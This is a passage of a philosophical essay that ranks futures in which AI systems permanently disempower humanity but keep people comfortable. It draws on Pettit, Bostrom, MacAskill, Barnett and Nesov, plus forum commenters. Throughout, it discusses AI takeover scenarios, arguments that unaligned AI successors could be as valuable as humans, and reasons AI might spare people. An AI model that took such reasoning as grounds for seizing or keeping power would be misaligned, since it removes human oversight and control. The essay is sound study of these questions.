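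Recent experiments with AI suggest the same. In Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), *Delegating in the Age of AI*, participants could delegate hiring and forecasting decisions to an AI system or a human. They delegated too little to both, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Their reluctance apparently had more to do with giving up the decision than with distrust of machines. But people willingly give up some decisions. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch 2026) describes an experiment in which participants faced moral choices that affected real donations. They delegated these choices to AI more often than to another person, and doing so let them shift the responsibility.

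Outside the laboratory, people seem to want AI to do the work while they make the final decisions. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults who had used AI about 45 tasks, from booking travel to coping with emotional distress. Respondents were happier to hand over travel and communication than health or professional work, and they wanted less automation when they feared it would make a task less fulfilling. Many would let AI do most of a task so long as they stayed involved or had final authority. The large-share and small-share cases could offer this arrangement within each person's own life.

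Lack of control may also damage health. The Whitehall II study has followed 10,308 London civil servants since the 1980s. In 1997 Hans Bosma, Michael Marmot and colleagues compared those who had little control over their work on two occasions, three years apart, with those who had a lot on both. Over about five years, the odds of new heart disease were 1.93 times as high in the low-control group. The researchers adjusted for other risk factors, but jobs with little control also tend to have lower pay and status, and it is hard to separate their effects. In 2012 Mika Kivimäki and colleagues pooled 13 European studies with almost 200,000 participants and found a smaller effect, a 23% higher risk of heart disease among people with job strain, meaning heavy demands and little control. A comfortable future may have no jobs to cause strain and better treatment for anyone who falls ill.

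None of this measures how much a person would lose by living in a civilisation that humans no longer steer. A participant who gave up a quiz bet went home to a society that people still ran, and a civil servant with an overbearing manager could vote, complain or resign. The experiments might therefore understate the harm of a total and permanent loss. They might also overstate it, because they measure control over a person's own money, whereas in two of the three cases people keep control over their own affairs and lose an influence that few of them ever felt. The experiments also don't show whether people would get used to the loss. At most, they show that many people value personal control for its own sake, that a sizeable minority would rather not have it, and that most would give up only a modest amount to keep it in small matters.

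### The kind master

Bales left open whether power that nobody uses can disempower anyone. The philosopher Philip Pettit is the best-known defender of the view that such power takes away freedom. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit considers a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave does as he likes, but only because the master allows it, and the master could change his mind. Pettit concludes that the slave is unfree, because freedom requires stronger protection from arbitrary interference than another's goodwill. On this view, people whom AI systems keep in comfort are unfree if those systems could take the comfort away at will, however unlikely they are to do so.

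One could accept all of this and still deny that their lives go worse, because a person can have less freedom without having less well-being. Pettit's case against domination rests partly on what it does to people. They live with uncertainty, they flatter their master and watch his moods, and they cannot deal with him as an equal. Even a kind master's slave would have good reason to flatter him and watch his moods, because kind people have bad days, and when they die their property passes to others. If an AI system's restraint were as dependable as gravity, people would have no moods to watch. They would still lack equal standing, but a hedonist would care about that only if it upset them.

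Critics of Pettit, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, argue that the probability of interference is what reduces freedom. By that measure, people under an AI system that would almost certainly never interfere are almost as free as people without one. Pettit replies that a low probability doesn't help if it depends on the master's will. For a self-interested person, much of this dispute becomes a practical question of why the AI systems are restrained. Goodwill that the systems could revise is worth less than a constraint they cannot remove, because the person has to rely on that restraint for centuries.

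Gradual disempowerment may not involve a master. Pettit holds that only an agent can dominate, whether a person or a group that acts as one, and that a system or network cannot. A single AI government would qualify, but a machine economy of millions of competing firms and AI systems with nobody in charge might not, although it could be just as hard to change. Having no master would spare people an indignity, but it would also leave them with nobody to appeal to if conditions got worse.

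### How much one person can use

No one person could do much with nearly all of the universe, so losing it would matter less than it sounds. Money does the most good when it pays for food, medicine and a safe home. Later purchases matter less because each person has one body and 24 hours in a day. Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers reported in 2023 that for most of some 33,000 working Americans, happiness kept rising with income, by a similar amount for each doubling. By that pattern, going from $50,000 to $100,000 a year would add about as much happiness as going from $500,000 to $1 million. Among the unhappiest fifth or so, happiness stopped rising at around $100,000.

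The ranking depends heavily on whether each doubling of resources brings the same benefit or the benefit shrinks to nothing. In the less generous version of the small-share case, civilisation never uses more than the Sun's energy. If ten billion people share a billionth of that energy, each has about 38 million watts. The average person today uses about 2,400 watts, counting industry and transport, so each would have about 16,000 times as much, or 14 doublings. If people directed all of the energy, each would have a billion times that share, or another 30 doublings.

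If every doubling adds the same amount to a person's well-being, someone in the small-share case gets 14 of the 44 possible steps, or about a third of the possible gain. In the large-share case, where people direct 1% of everything, they get about 37 steps, or 85%. Suppose instead that there is a best life a human can have, and that each doubling closes half of the remaining distance to it. After 14 doublings, less than a ten-thousandth of the distance remains, so someone in the small-share case has lost practically nothing. Both assumptions involve diminishing returns, but a person with a tiny share loses little only if well-being has a ceiling. Surveys can't show which assumption is right, because the incomes they cover span only a few doublings.

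There is probably something like a limit to how much extra resources can benefit people who want a recognisably human life. Nesov's objection to the small-share case concerns people who want more than that. A mind that intends to keep growing, or to live until the stars burn out, could use almost any amount of energy. Access to some goods also depends on how much other people have. The flat with the best view in a city goes to the highest bidder, and making everyone a thousand times richer doesn't create another such view. But this is equally true under flourishing, so it is a reason to prefer flourishing only if people would be competing with machines for the same flat.

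### The ranking

The theories disagree mainly about the shaped-preferences case:

| What makes life go well | Large-share case | Small-share case | Shaped-preferences case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Close to flourishing | Close to flourishing, if benefits have a ceiling | Possibly the best of the three |
| Getting what one wants | Close for most people, worse for those who want humans in charge | As large-share, but worse for people with vast ambitions | Excellent if planted wants count, poor if they don't |
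| A list of objective goods | Somewhat below flourishing | Slightly below large-share | Far below the other two |

Flourishing comes first on nearly any view because it offers everything the large-share and small-share cases do, plus influence. A hedonist, though, could rank all three equally. The large-share case comes next, just ahead of the small-share case, and the difference is small for anyone who wants an ordinary human life.

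For most people, both should rank above life today, largely because they could live much longer. A healthy 40-year-old in a rich country can expect about 40 more years. If medicine in a comfortable future gave them 400 years of the same quality, they would have ten times as much life left, and losing a one in 60 million chance of swinging an election would seem a small loss. People who think 80 or 90 years is enough would have to compare the quality of the two lives instead. They would gain better health and freedom from work they dislike, but could lose the sense that anyone needs them. A person with a satisfying job and little interest in living longer could reasonably prefer life today.

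The shaped-preferences case could rank anywhere from near the top to level with death. It is hard to believe that a long, contented life among friends is worse than none. But Nesov said that if manipulation is strong enough, the original person no longer exists. If so, a self-interested person has no more reason to look forward to that contentment than to a stranger's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar worry that the experience machine, by wiping its user's memory, might replace them with someone else. The original person would survive milder shaping, and their life would rank somewhere between these extremes.

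### What odds to accept

Suppose a self-interested woman thinks life in the small-share case would be as long as under flourishing and 80% as good. On the scale of the standard gamble, where death is 0 and flourishing is 1, she values the small-share case at 0.8. If she cares only about the average result, she should refuse any gamble between flourishing and death that offers less than an 80% chance of flourishing.

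Most people are averse to risk when their life is at stake. If the value she places on an outcome rises with the square root of its well-being, she needs a chance of √0.8, or about 89%. The length of life matters just as much as its quality. If the AI systems allowed her only half as many years as she would have under flourishing, the small-share case would be worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and without risk aversion she should accept any chance above 40%.

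The experiments can't supply the 80%, because what a person gives up to control a laboratory project doesn't show what they would give up to live in a self-governing civilisation. People gave up between 5% and 17% on average to keep a decision, which would value life without control at between 0.83 and 0.95 and make almost any gamble with death look foolish. A self-interested person has to choose the number from their own view of what makes life worthwhile. Someone who puts most of the value in shaping the future could reasonably choose 0.3, and should then take a gamble with death that would horrify other people.

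### What changes with children

A strictly self-interested parent counts a child's fate only as far as it affects the parent's own life. Most parents also care about their children for the children's sake, and that can change the ranking. The odds they would need to accept the gamble change when parents and children would fare differently. If everyone in the family would find the small-share case 80% as good as flourishing, the odds stay the same, because they would all live or die together.

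A mother of two might give each child's life the same weight as her own. She expects her own life in the small-share case to be worth 0.8, since she grew up making her own decisions and will go on doing so. But she fears that AI systems will bring up her children to want whatever suits those systems, so she values their lives at only 0.5 each. The family's average is (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.6, so she should accept a gamble with a 60% chance of success, although she would have insisted on 80% if she were considering only herself. Another mother might value her own life at 0.6 because she would miss the old world, and her children's lives at 0.9 each because they never knew it. Her average is 0.8, so she should insist on an 80% chance of success, although she would have accepted 60% for herself alone.

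The effect is largest for people who will not live to see that future. If comfortable disempowerment arrives after a dying man's death, it is worth no more to him than extinction. If he considers only himself, he should take any gamble that offers some chance of a cure and a flourishing life, even if failure would kill everyone. Suppose instead that he has two children, whose lives would be worth 0.8 each without the gamble, and he counts them equally with himself. The family's average without the gamble is then (0 + 0.8 + 0.8) ÷ 3, or about 0.53, so he should gamble only if the chance of success is above about 53%.

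Parents also have more reason to care about the size of the human share. One person may be unable to use more than a tiny fraction of the Sun's energy, but descendants have to divide whatever there is. If the population doubled every 30 years and humanity's billionth never grew, population growth would cancel the 14 doublings that made everyone so rich in about 420 years, leaving each person with the energy people use today. Humans could avoid this by having fewer children. Otherwise they would need a larger share, which they would have no power to take.

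## How an impartial evaluator would rank it

An impartial evaluator who counts future lives would rank comfortable disempowerment mainly by what AI systems do with everything people no longer control. If the systems create lives as good as any that people would have created, the outcome is nearly as good as flourishing. If they create nothing of value, it is barely better than extinction, and if they create suffering, it could be worse than extinction.

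### How a catastrophe could leave everyone alive

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half covers futures in which nobody dies. Bostrom compared them with personal disasters, and put life imprisonment in the same class as death because both take away a person's chance to live the life they hoped for. Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose citizens are healthy and content, counts as an existential disaster on this definition because its rulers have permanently stopped humanity from developing further.

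Another of Bostrom's categories, the "whimper", is closer to gradual disempowerment. An advanced civilisation arises but slowly and irreversibly changes until the things we value have vanished or survive only to a tiny degree. Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* describes a similar category, "flawed realisation", in which a civilisation masters its technology but achieves only a small part of what it could have. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord lists three ways of losing humanity's potential: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent dystopia, in which civilisation survives "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

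All these definitions compare what happens with what could have happened. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) estimates in *Better Futures* that a civilisation from Earth could affect 20 billion galaxies, five times Nesov's figure. In the small-share case, people would direct the equivalent of 20 of them. If people would have filled the rest with good lives, and AI systems fill them with nothing of value, almost all the good that the future could have held is lost, however comfortable the survivors are.

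The definitions do not settle whether comfortable disempowerment qualifies as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's 2002 wording refers to intelligent life that originated on Earth, which includes AI systems, so the outcome would not be a catastrophe in his sense if they fulfilled that life's potential without us. *The Precipice* refers to humanity's potential, which makes the loss of human control look worse, but a world that AI systems ran well would not have "little or no value". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, also discusses whether to define catastrophe as a loss of potential or as a loss of expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by probability. If people had a 1% chance of regaining their influence, they would still have the potential to flourish, but most of the expected value could be gone.

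### A formula for the ranking

The standard gamble's scale works here too, with flourishing at 1 and extinction with no successor at 0. Suppose that value grows in proportion to resources, so that two galaxies of good lives are worth twice as much as one. People direct a share s of all resources, and we can assume they use it as well as they would under flourishing, which contributes s × 1. AI systems direct the remaining 1 − s. Let a be the value they produce per unit of resources, relative to flourishing. Then:

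Comfortable disempowerment = s + (1 − s)a

If everyone dies and an AI civilisation uses all the resources equally well, the result is *a*. The table gives the values for the large-share and small-share cases. The shaped-preferences case would score lower than whichever of those cases has the same share if the shaping itself makes people's lives worse.

| Value AI produces (a) | Large-share case (s = 1%) | Small-share case (s = one billionth) | Extinction with an AI successor | Extinction with no successor |
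|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.5000000005 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.000000001 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | −0.089 | −0.0999999989 | −0.1 | 0 |

The small-share case scores almost the same as extinction with an AI successor in every row. The difference is s(1 − a), so the survival of the whole human population changes the score only around the ninth decimal place. The large-share case scores somewhat higher, but even there a matters much more than s unless a is close to zero.

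When a is negative, comfortable disempowerment can be worse than an empty universe. A happy human society on 1% of the resources makes up for a harmful AI civilisation only if a is above about −0.01. In the small-share case, the outcome is worse than an empty universe once a falls just a billionth below zero. If an existential catastrophe means losing most of the future's value, then by the same formula comfortable disempowerment with a small human share is one if AI systems use their resources less than half as well as people would under flourishing.

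The self-interested woman who valued the small-share case at 0.8 needed an 80% chance of flourishing before she would risk death. If a is 0, an impartial evaluator who uses the formula should accept a two-in-a-billion chance of flourishing. If failure would leave the universe empty, a higher a makes the evaluator more cautious, and at a = 0.5 they need a chance of just over 50%.

But suppose failure means that humans go extinct and an AI successor remains. A gamble with a chance p of flourishing is then worth p + (1 − p)a, which exceeds the value of comfortable disempowerment by (p − s)(1 − a). For any a below 1, the evaluator should gamble whenever p is greater than s, so they should risk everybody's life for a two-in-a-billion chance of flourishing even if AI systems would do fairly well with the universe.

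Many people will take this as a reason to reject the formula. MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote two of the essays in *Better Futures*, offer a less drastic response. They point out that someone can consider an outcome more valuable and still think it wrong to choose it, for example because nobody should take large risks on other people's behalf. Because the formula compares only outcomes, an evaluator who sees a special wrong in killing eight billion people would have to add it separately.

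It also assumes that a is the same whether or not people survive. AI systems that keep humans comfortable may have some concern for other minds, and systems that kill everyone probably have less. If a were 0.3 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, comfortable disempowerment would be better by 0.1, which is over a hundred million times what people's own billionth adds. Human survival would then matter mostly as evidence that the AI systems have some concern for other minds. It would be weaker evidence if people survived only because property law protected them or because removing them was not worth the trouble.

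### Could an AI civilisation be worth as much as ours?

Barnett (2024) thinks a could well be close to 1. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* starts from total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome contains the greatest sum of well-being, no matter whose it is. The usual argument for preventing extinction, that it would leave the universe empty, applies to extinction by a giant asteroid but not to replacement by AI systems, which would probably build a civilisation of their own. A total utilitarian who prefers human control therefore needs some reason to think that AI systems would create less well-being than people would.

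Without such a reason, Barnett suspects, the preference rests on attachment to the human species as such. Someone with this attachment might delay a cure for ageing by 100 years, accepting billions of early deaths, to make human extinction one percentage point less likely. Barnett calls the view speciesist because it denies that an AI civilisation could, even in principle, be as valuable as ours. The formula itself has no term for species. Barnett's label fits someone who would insist on human control even if a were 1, but not someone who expects a to be low because of what they believe about AI systems' minds and goals.

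The ranking depends heavily on whether the AI systems would be conscious. Barnett notes that many people think both octopuses and humans are conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm over 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved more than once in such different animals, it is probably not a rare accident. Most theories of consciousness also explain it by kinds of information processing that machines could do as well as animals. Even a system with a pointless goal could find satisfaction in reaching it. To Barnett, a person's desire for a luxury watch does not seem much worthier than an AI system's desire to make a paperclip.

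A commenter on the essay explained why this leaves many people unmoved. They think of intelligence as the ability to steer the world towards a goal, and of consciousness, joy and friendship as things humans also happen to have. On this view, the fact that consciousness evolved separately in octopuses is little evidence about a machine that is only good at reaching goals. The commenter doubted this view but worried that AI systems might spend far more time working than enjoying the results, and that fear and stress might make them work better. An AI civilisation could therefore be full of conscious beings and still have negative value.

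The dispute about values is harder to settle. Barnett expects AI systems to pick up many human moral ideas because developers train them largely on human writing. Humans also do poorly by utilitarian standards. Few of us want to fill the universe with happy beings, and most would rather keep a wilderness than cover it with data centres that could run vast numbers of contented minds. Barnett expects people with obedient AI systems to spend most of their resources on themselves. A few billion very rich humans might then be worth less than a far larger population of AI systems that each consumed little. If so, a would be above 1, and an impartial evaluator would rank comfortable disempowerment above flourishing, and extinction with an AI successor above both.

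Barnett also quotes Christiano, who thought people were too quick to compare AI systems with children. Christiano found it just as realistic to compare them with corporations and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of profit.

A commenter named Rohin offered a model of why people might prefer human control without being speciesist. In it, there are a million possible sets of values, and humans hold a thousand of them, including Rohin's. Rohin's set would get a thousandth of the total weight if AI systems weighted every human set equally, but only a millionth on average if they picked their values at random from the whole million. Anyone who cares about a particular set of values, including utilitarianism, therefore does better by keeping the people who hold those values in charge than by having new values picked at random.

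Barnett answered that new generations of humans also draw new values. Utilitarianism hardly existed 500 or 1,000 years ago, and our descendants may abandon it. Rohin agreed that this was a concern but expected future humans to share more of today's values than AI systems would, because they share more of our background. The model's conclusion depends heavily on how random the draw is. If AI systems were equally likely to draw from the thousand human sets or the full million, Rohin's values would get about one two-thousandth of the weight on average. That is half of what they would get under human control, so the advantage of human control would shrink from a thousandfold to twofold.

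Another commenter, who works on AI safety, objected that a computer running experiences designed to be as good as possible could contain far more value than one whose programs happened to enjoy their work. If so, the value of a future depends mainly on how many resources go to beings who set out to create good lives. The commenter expected thoughtful humans to converge on views like the commenter's own much more than AI systems would. Barnett replied that happiness is worth the same whether a being seeks it for itself or creates it for others, and that an AI system might well want a great deal of it for itself.

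Barnett says that people who expect aligned AI to bring about more consciousness should argue for that view, not assume it. But someone who claims that an AI civilisation would be about as valuable as ours also needs to argue for it. Barnett comes close to that claim in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, where he says that unaligned AI systems have "comparable moral value to humans". Even if AI systems matter as much as people, it doesn't follow that they would use the universe well, since people often use resources badly.

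An evaluator who is unsure of a, and thinks that 1, 0 and −0.1 are equally likely, should use their average, 0.3, rather than 1. The evidence supports a wide range for a, with no good reason to rule out either end. For a to be near 1, AI systems would also have to produce a future about as good as flourishing, which is by definition a future that goes well. People who kept control might not manage that either.

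### Human-run futures may fall short as well

MacAskill thinks humanity's chance of avoiding extinction, permanent disempowerment and similar catastrophes this century is above 80%. But he expects that even if humanity avoids them, the future will be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, eliminating the risk of catastrophe would add 2% of the best feasible future's value (0.2 × 0.1). Making the future as good as feasible whenever humanity avoids catastrophe would add 72% (0.8 × 0.9), or 36 times as much.

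To explain why survivors might do so badly, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Wars have stopped and nature has recovered. This society could still waste most of its potential. Its people might treat conscious digital minds as software they own, let whoever reached a galaxy first keep it, or never leave the solar system. If only pleasure matters, their art and scholarship might use up resources that could have supported far more bliss. But devoting everything to bliss would also be a mistake if achievement and friendship matter too. People might never notice such mistakes, because none of them need make anyone unhappy.

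MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem with a model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. Six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021 because one of them is close to zero. If there are five independent factors and each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the expected product is about 0.03.

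The model is probably too pessimistic in treating its five factors as independent, since a civilisation wise enough to treat digital minds well might also be wise about sharing out space. If all five factors always had the same value, the expected product would be one sixth, more than five times the model's figure. But the model is probably too optimistic in leaving out futures that are worse than nothing, since no factor can be negative.

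We can add this to the formula by letting h be the value people would really get from each unit of resources, relative to flourishing. Comfortable disempowerment is then worth sh + (1 − s)a and keeping control is worth h, so keeping control is better by (1 − s)(h − a). If h is 1 and a is 0, the difference is nearly the whole value of a flourishing future. If h is 0.1 and a is still 0, the difference is only a tenth as large. If h is 0.1 and a is 0.5, keeping control would make the future worse, though neither outcome would come close to flourishing.

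However, an evaluator who lowers h should also lower a, because if people are likely to miss a narrow target, AI systems with different values are likely to miss it too. Whether AI systems would do worse than people depends on which minds would agree after careful reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish three possibilities: almost everyone reaches different conclusions, humans agree with each other but not with AI systems or aliens, or many humans, AI systems and aliens reach the same view.

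Human control has a large advantage only if humans agree with one another and AI systems do not join them, as the AI safety commenter expected. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is less plausible than people commonly assume. If only a very narrow range of futures is best, the preferences humans share are too vague to lead them all there. They would need something else, such as better arguments for the correct moral view, and AI systems could follow those arguments too. The gap between human and AI control would then be small, with both at the top of the scale. If nobody agrees, most human-run futures are also poor by any one person's standards, so the gap is again small, but both are near the bottom.

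MacAskill still suspects that most readers will think an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. But he sees no strong reason to be confident of that and yet have no opinion on whether American or Chinese dominance would produce the better future. The comparison helps make uncertainty about an AI civilisation feel more familiar, but it may understate how different AI systems could be from humans, since Americans and Chinese people have nearly identical brains and are certainly conscious.

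### If there is a limit to how good the future can be

Under the formula, value has no upper limit, so more resources can always do proportionally more good. This can lead to what philosophers call fanaticism. An evaluator who reasons this way would prefer a one in 100,000 chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise over a guaranteed common-sense utopia in our solar system. Some philosophers avoid that conclusion by supposing that value does have an upper limit.

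A limit on value can change the ranking completely. MacAskill and Moorhouse give common-sense utopia an illustrative score of 0.0001 (standing for any tiny amount) if value is unbounded and 0.8 if it is bounded. People in the small-share case could have something close to a common-sense utopia, so an evaluator who believes in a limit might value that case at about 0.8 even if a is 0, which is what the self-interested woman thought it was worth. The near-tie between this case and extinction with an AI successor then disappears, because people create nearly all the value there is. If the AI civilisation contains enough good lives to approach the limit without people, the near-tie returns, with both cases close to 1.

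These results hold only if the limit applies to the difference our own civilisation makes, rather than to the value of the whole universe. The universe is probably so large, and contains so many other civilisations, that anything our descendants add changes its total value very little. A curve that flattens out is still almost straight over such a short stretch, so under a limit on total value, twice the resources would again do about twice as much good, and the original formula would apply. Limiting only our civilisation's contribution is odd, because the value of a happy life would then depend on whether it belonged to a civilisation that began on Earth.

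The evaluator also has to decide how to combine good and bad. One way is to limit the total good and the total bad separately, then subtract the bad from the good. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star gets more than halfway to the limit on good, and an equal amount of bad counts as much against the total. Then one star system of misery would remove more than half of the achievable value, even if everything else were perfect. There are about 10²² stars within reach, and in the small-share case AI systems control nearly all of them, so misery around one of those stars could cancel most of the value of an ideal human society.

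The alternative is to subtract the bad from the good first and apply a limit to the result. This penalises a little misery less, but it makes the ranking unstable. By itself, an AI civilisation with millions of galaxies of joy and misery that exactly cancel out would be worth no more than extinction. Adding one comfortable human society would raise the score to 0.8, although the universe would have hardly changed. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this implausible, and conclude that few believable moral views make a mostly great future easy to reach.

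An evaluator who is unsure whether value has a limit might average the results from different views. MacAskill and Moorhouse give equal weight to one unbounded view and two bounded ones, and get (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) ÷ 3, or about 0.53, for common-sense utopia. This average assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject that assumption, using an example from astronomy. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. An evaluator who kept the value of the best feasible future at 1 would then have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its former weight in decisions about anything of a known size. That would be absurd, because a moral view shouldn't matter less when more turns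 out to be at stake.

The choice of method can reverse a decision. In another of their examples, a cautious option offers a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. A bolder option offers a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a terrible dystopia. The simple average strongly favours the cautious option. A method that adjusts for how widely each view's scores vary rates the two almost equally, and one that compares the views in pairs rates the bolder option much higher. MacAskill and Moorhouse leave open which method is right, but the ones they find most plausible give unbounded views more influence over the upside than the simple average does. An evaluator who is unsure about limits should therefore probably value the small-share case at less than 0.53 if a is 0.

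### If suffering counts for more

The value of a also depends on how much happiness it takes to make up for suffering, which people could disagree about even if they agreed on every fact about an AI civilisation. Suppose an AI civilisation devotes 90% of its resources to lives as good as those under flourishing and 10% to equally intense suffering. If happiness and suffering have equal weight, a is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. MacAskill estimates that suffering should have around four to ten times the weight of happiness. With a weight of four, a falls to 0.5. With a weight of ten, it is −0.1, and comfortable disempowerment is worse than extinction with no successor in both the large-share and small-share cases.

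Some philosophers think that no amount of happiness can make up for severe suffering. On that view, extinction with no successor is better than any future that contains severe suffering, even an otherwise flourishing one. Comfortable disempowerment again ranks close to extinction with an AI successor, because the machine economy produces most of the suffering in both. Which of the two is worse depends on whether the AI systems treat other minds better when people are still around.

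Human extinction might not prevent much suffering. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not evolve to rebuild civilisation. He also estimates a roughly even chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. An AI civilisation would probably keep the aliens out. Someone who wants as little suffering as possible would therefore have to compare the AI systems with these possible replacements as well as with an empty universe.

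A concern about suffering does not automatically favour human control either. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being over the past few centuries. A human civilisation that took similar farms to other planets could be worse than a machine economy with no conscious workers. But people might also use their influence to abolish such farms, and they would lose that chance if they lost their influence.

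### Whether possible people count

Every ranking so far gives weight to beings who may never exist. On a person-affecting view, only people who exist now, or will exist whatever we choose, count in ranking outcomes. An evaluator can hold this view and still be impartial by giving equal weight to all eight billion people alive today. The 20 billion galaxies then matter only to the extent that those people can use them. Both kinds of extinction rank equally last, because an AI civilisation that arrives after everyone has died would not benefit any of the people who count.

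The resulting numbers are similar to a self-interested person's. Suppose six billion people would find the small-share case 90% as good as flourishing, and the other two billion, who care deeply about self-government, would find it only half as good. The average is (6 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 8 = 0.8. An evaluator who gives everyone equal weight would give up the small-share case for a gamble between flourishing and extinction only if the chance of flourishing were at least 80%. The evaluator's ranking differs from a self-interested person's mainly when people's situations differ. For example, the dying man who would gamble everything on a cure counts here as one person among eight billion.

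Barnett finds this position and total utilitarianism more convincing than the wish to preserve humanity for its own sake. Barnett thinks human extinction would be terrible mainly because everyone alive would die, and not much worse than the deaths from old age that would otherwise come over several decades. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that if a desirable future has to include most of the people now alive, even a smooth transition to an advanced civilisation would be an existential disaster if it took eighty years, because nearly all of them would be dead. Delay matters less to someone who counts all future lives, because the reachable universe shrinks by only about one part in five billion each year, according to *The precipice*.

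Parfit illustrated this disagreement in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He saw a much greater difference between the two wars, because only the second would end human history and prevent all the lives that might have followed. On a person-affecting view, the second war is worse only because it kills another 1% of the population, which today would be 80 million people.

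Parfit also described a well-known difficulty with person-affecting views. Small changes in people's lives alter when they have children, and therefore which children are born. A major decision about AI would soon affect almost every conception on Earth, so nearly everyone alive in 2150 would owe their existence to it. If we count only people who will exist whatever we choose, we leave out almost everyone born after the decision. A policy that gave today's adults a pleasant old age and their great-grandchildren short, painful lives would then be no worse than one that let everybody flourish, which few people can accept. Some philosophers respond by counting the suffering of possible people but not the happiness they would miss by never existing. On that view, a miserable AI civilisation would be a serious objection to comfortable disempowerment, but a happy one would not count in its favour.

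Total utilitarians have to accept conclusions that are just as hard to believe, including the two-in-a-billion gamble with everyone's life. An evaluator who cannot choose between the views might give each some weight. If the small-share case is worth 0.8 to the people now alive and a is 0, the evaluator would value it at 0.6 after giving the person-affecting view three quarters of the weight, or at 0.2 after giving that view one quarter. These figures put both views on the same scale from extinction to flourishing, and MacAskill and Moorhouse showed how much can depend on the choice of scale.

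Whether evaluators care about themselves or about others therefore does not explain most of the disagreement about comfortable disempowerment. An evaluator who cares equally about eight billion living people can agree closely with someone who cares about only one. Another impartial evaluator, who also counts the people and AI systems that might exist later, could value the same outcome anywhere from nearly 1 to below zero. An evaluator who counts only the living would have no reason to change the 0.8 after learning that the AI systems would leave people in comfort but fill distant galaxies with misery.

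## How likely people are to survive and stay comfortable

For comfortable disempowerment to happen, people must permanently lose their influence, survive the loss, and stay well provided for afterwards. Its probability is the chance of the loss, times the chance that people survive if it happens, times the chance that comfort lasts if they survive. If these chances were 50%, 60% and 70%, for example, the probability would be 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21%.

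The chance of survival depends on whether we mean humanity's survival or an individual's. If AI systems killed half of all people at random, humanity would survive, but each person would have only a 50% chance of surviving. Someone impartial who thinks mainly about future generations will care most about humanity's chance, while someone self-interested needs to know their own.

### Why AI systems might keep people alive

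In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov expects something like the small-share case because a mature superintelligence could easily provide for people. It could build anything that physics allows, so good housing and medicine would take it almost no effort. Only matter and energy would be scarce for it, and people need very little of either.

Nesov compares people's position with that of animals today. The species now at risk of extinction are those that are hard to protect, for instance because the harm is hard to notice or a response is hard to coordinate. Farmed animals suffer because they are useful, as a side effect of producing food cheaply. People would be easy for a superintelligence to protect, and it would have no use for them, so it would gain nothing by treating them badly.

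AI systems would still need some reason to protect humans. Nesov counts on slight goodwill, which they could pick up from human writing or from partly successful attempts to align them. Most people would not want a civilisation of intelligent octopuses to die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources, and AI systems might likewise prefer that humans survive. If they could also stop their own values from drifting, the goodwill would last indefinitely. Nesov thinks the main danger lies in the transition, before AI systems have an overwhelming advantage. That period could last decades if the first human-level AI systems decide that superintelligence is too dangerous for them as well and hold back its development.

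People could end up comfortable but powerless across a wide range of AI generosity. If a billionth of all resources keeps people comfortable and 1% still leaves them unable to steer anything, the AI systems' generosity could vary ten-million-fold without changing the outcome. One commenter instead called this a fragile balance, in which people would die if AI systems cared about them a little less and would get real power if the systems cared a little more.

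Another commenter doubted that AI would spare humanity just because doing so would take few resources. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would take about the same share of its resources as a couple of dollars is of a billionaire's wealth, and billionaires do not give everyone a couple of dollars. Nesov replied that even billionaires and governments cannot afford to solve every problem of that kind, whereas humanity is a single conspicuous case that AI systems would easily have the resources to handle. Someone else pointed out that people do spend a little on endangered species, and that a similar fraction of an AI civilisation's resources would be enough to save us.

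Nesov accepts that the argument fails without the goodwill, and also concedes that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. Nesov would say that the future of humanity had survived, but a self-interested evaluator would be dead, along with everyone who matters under a person-affecting view.

### If AI systems seize power

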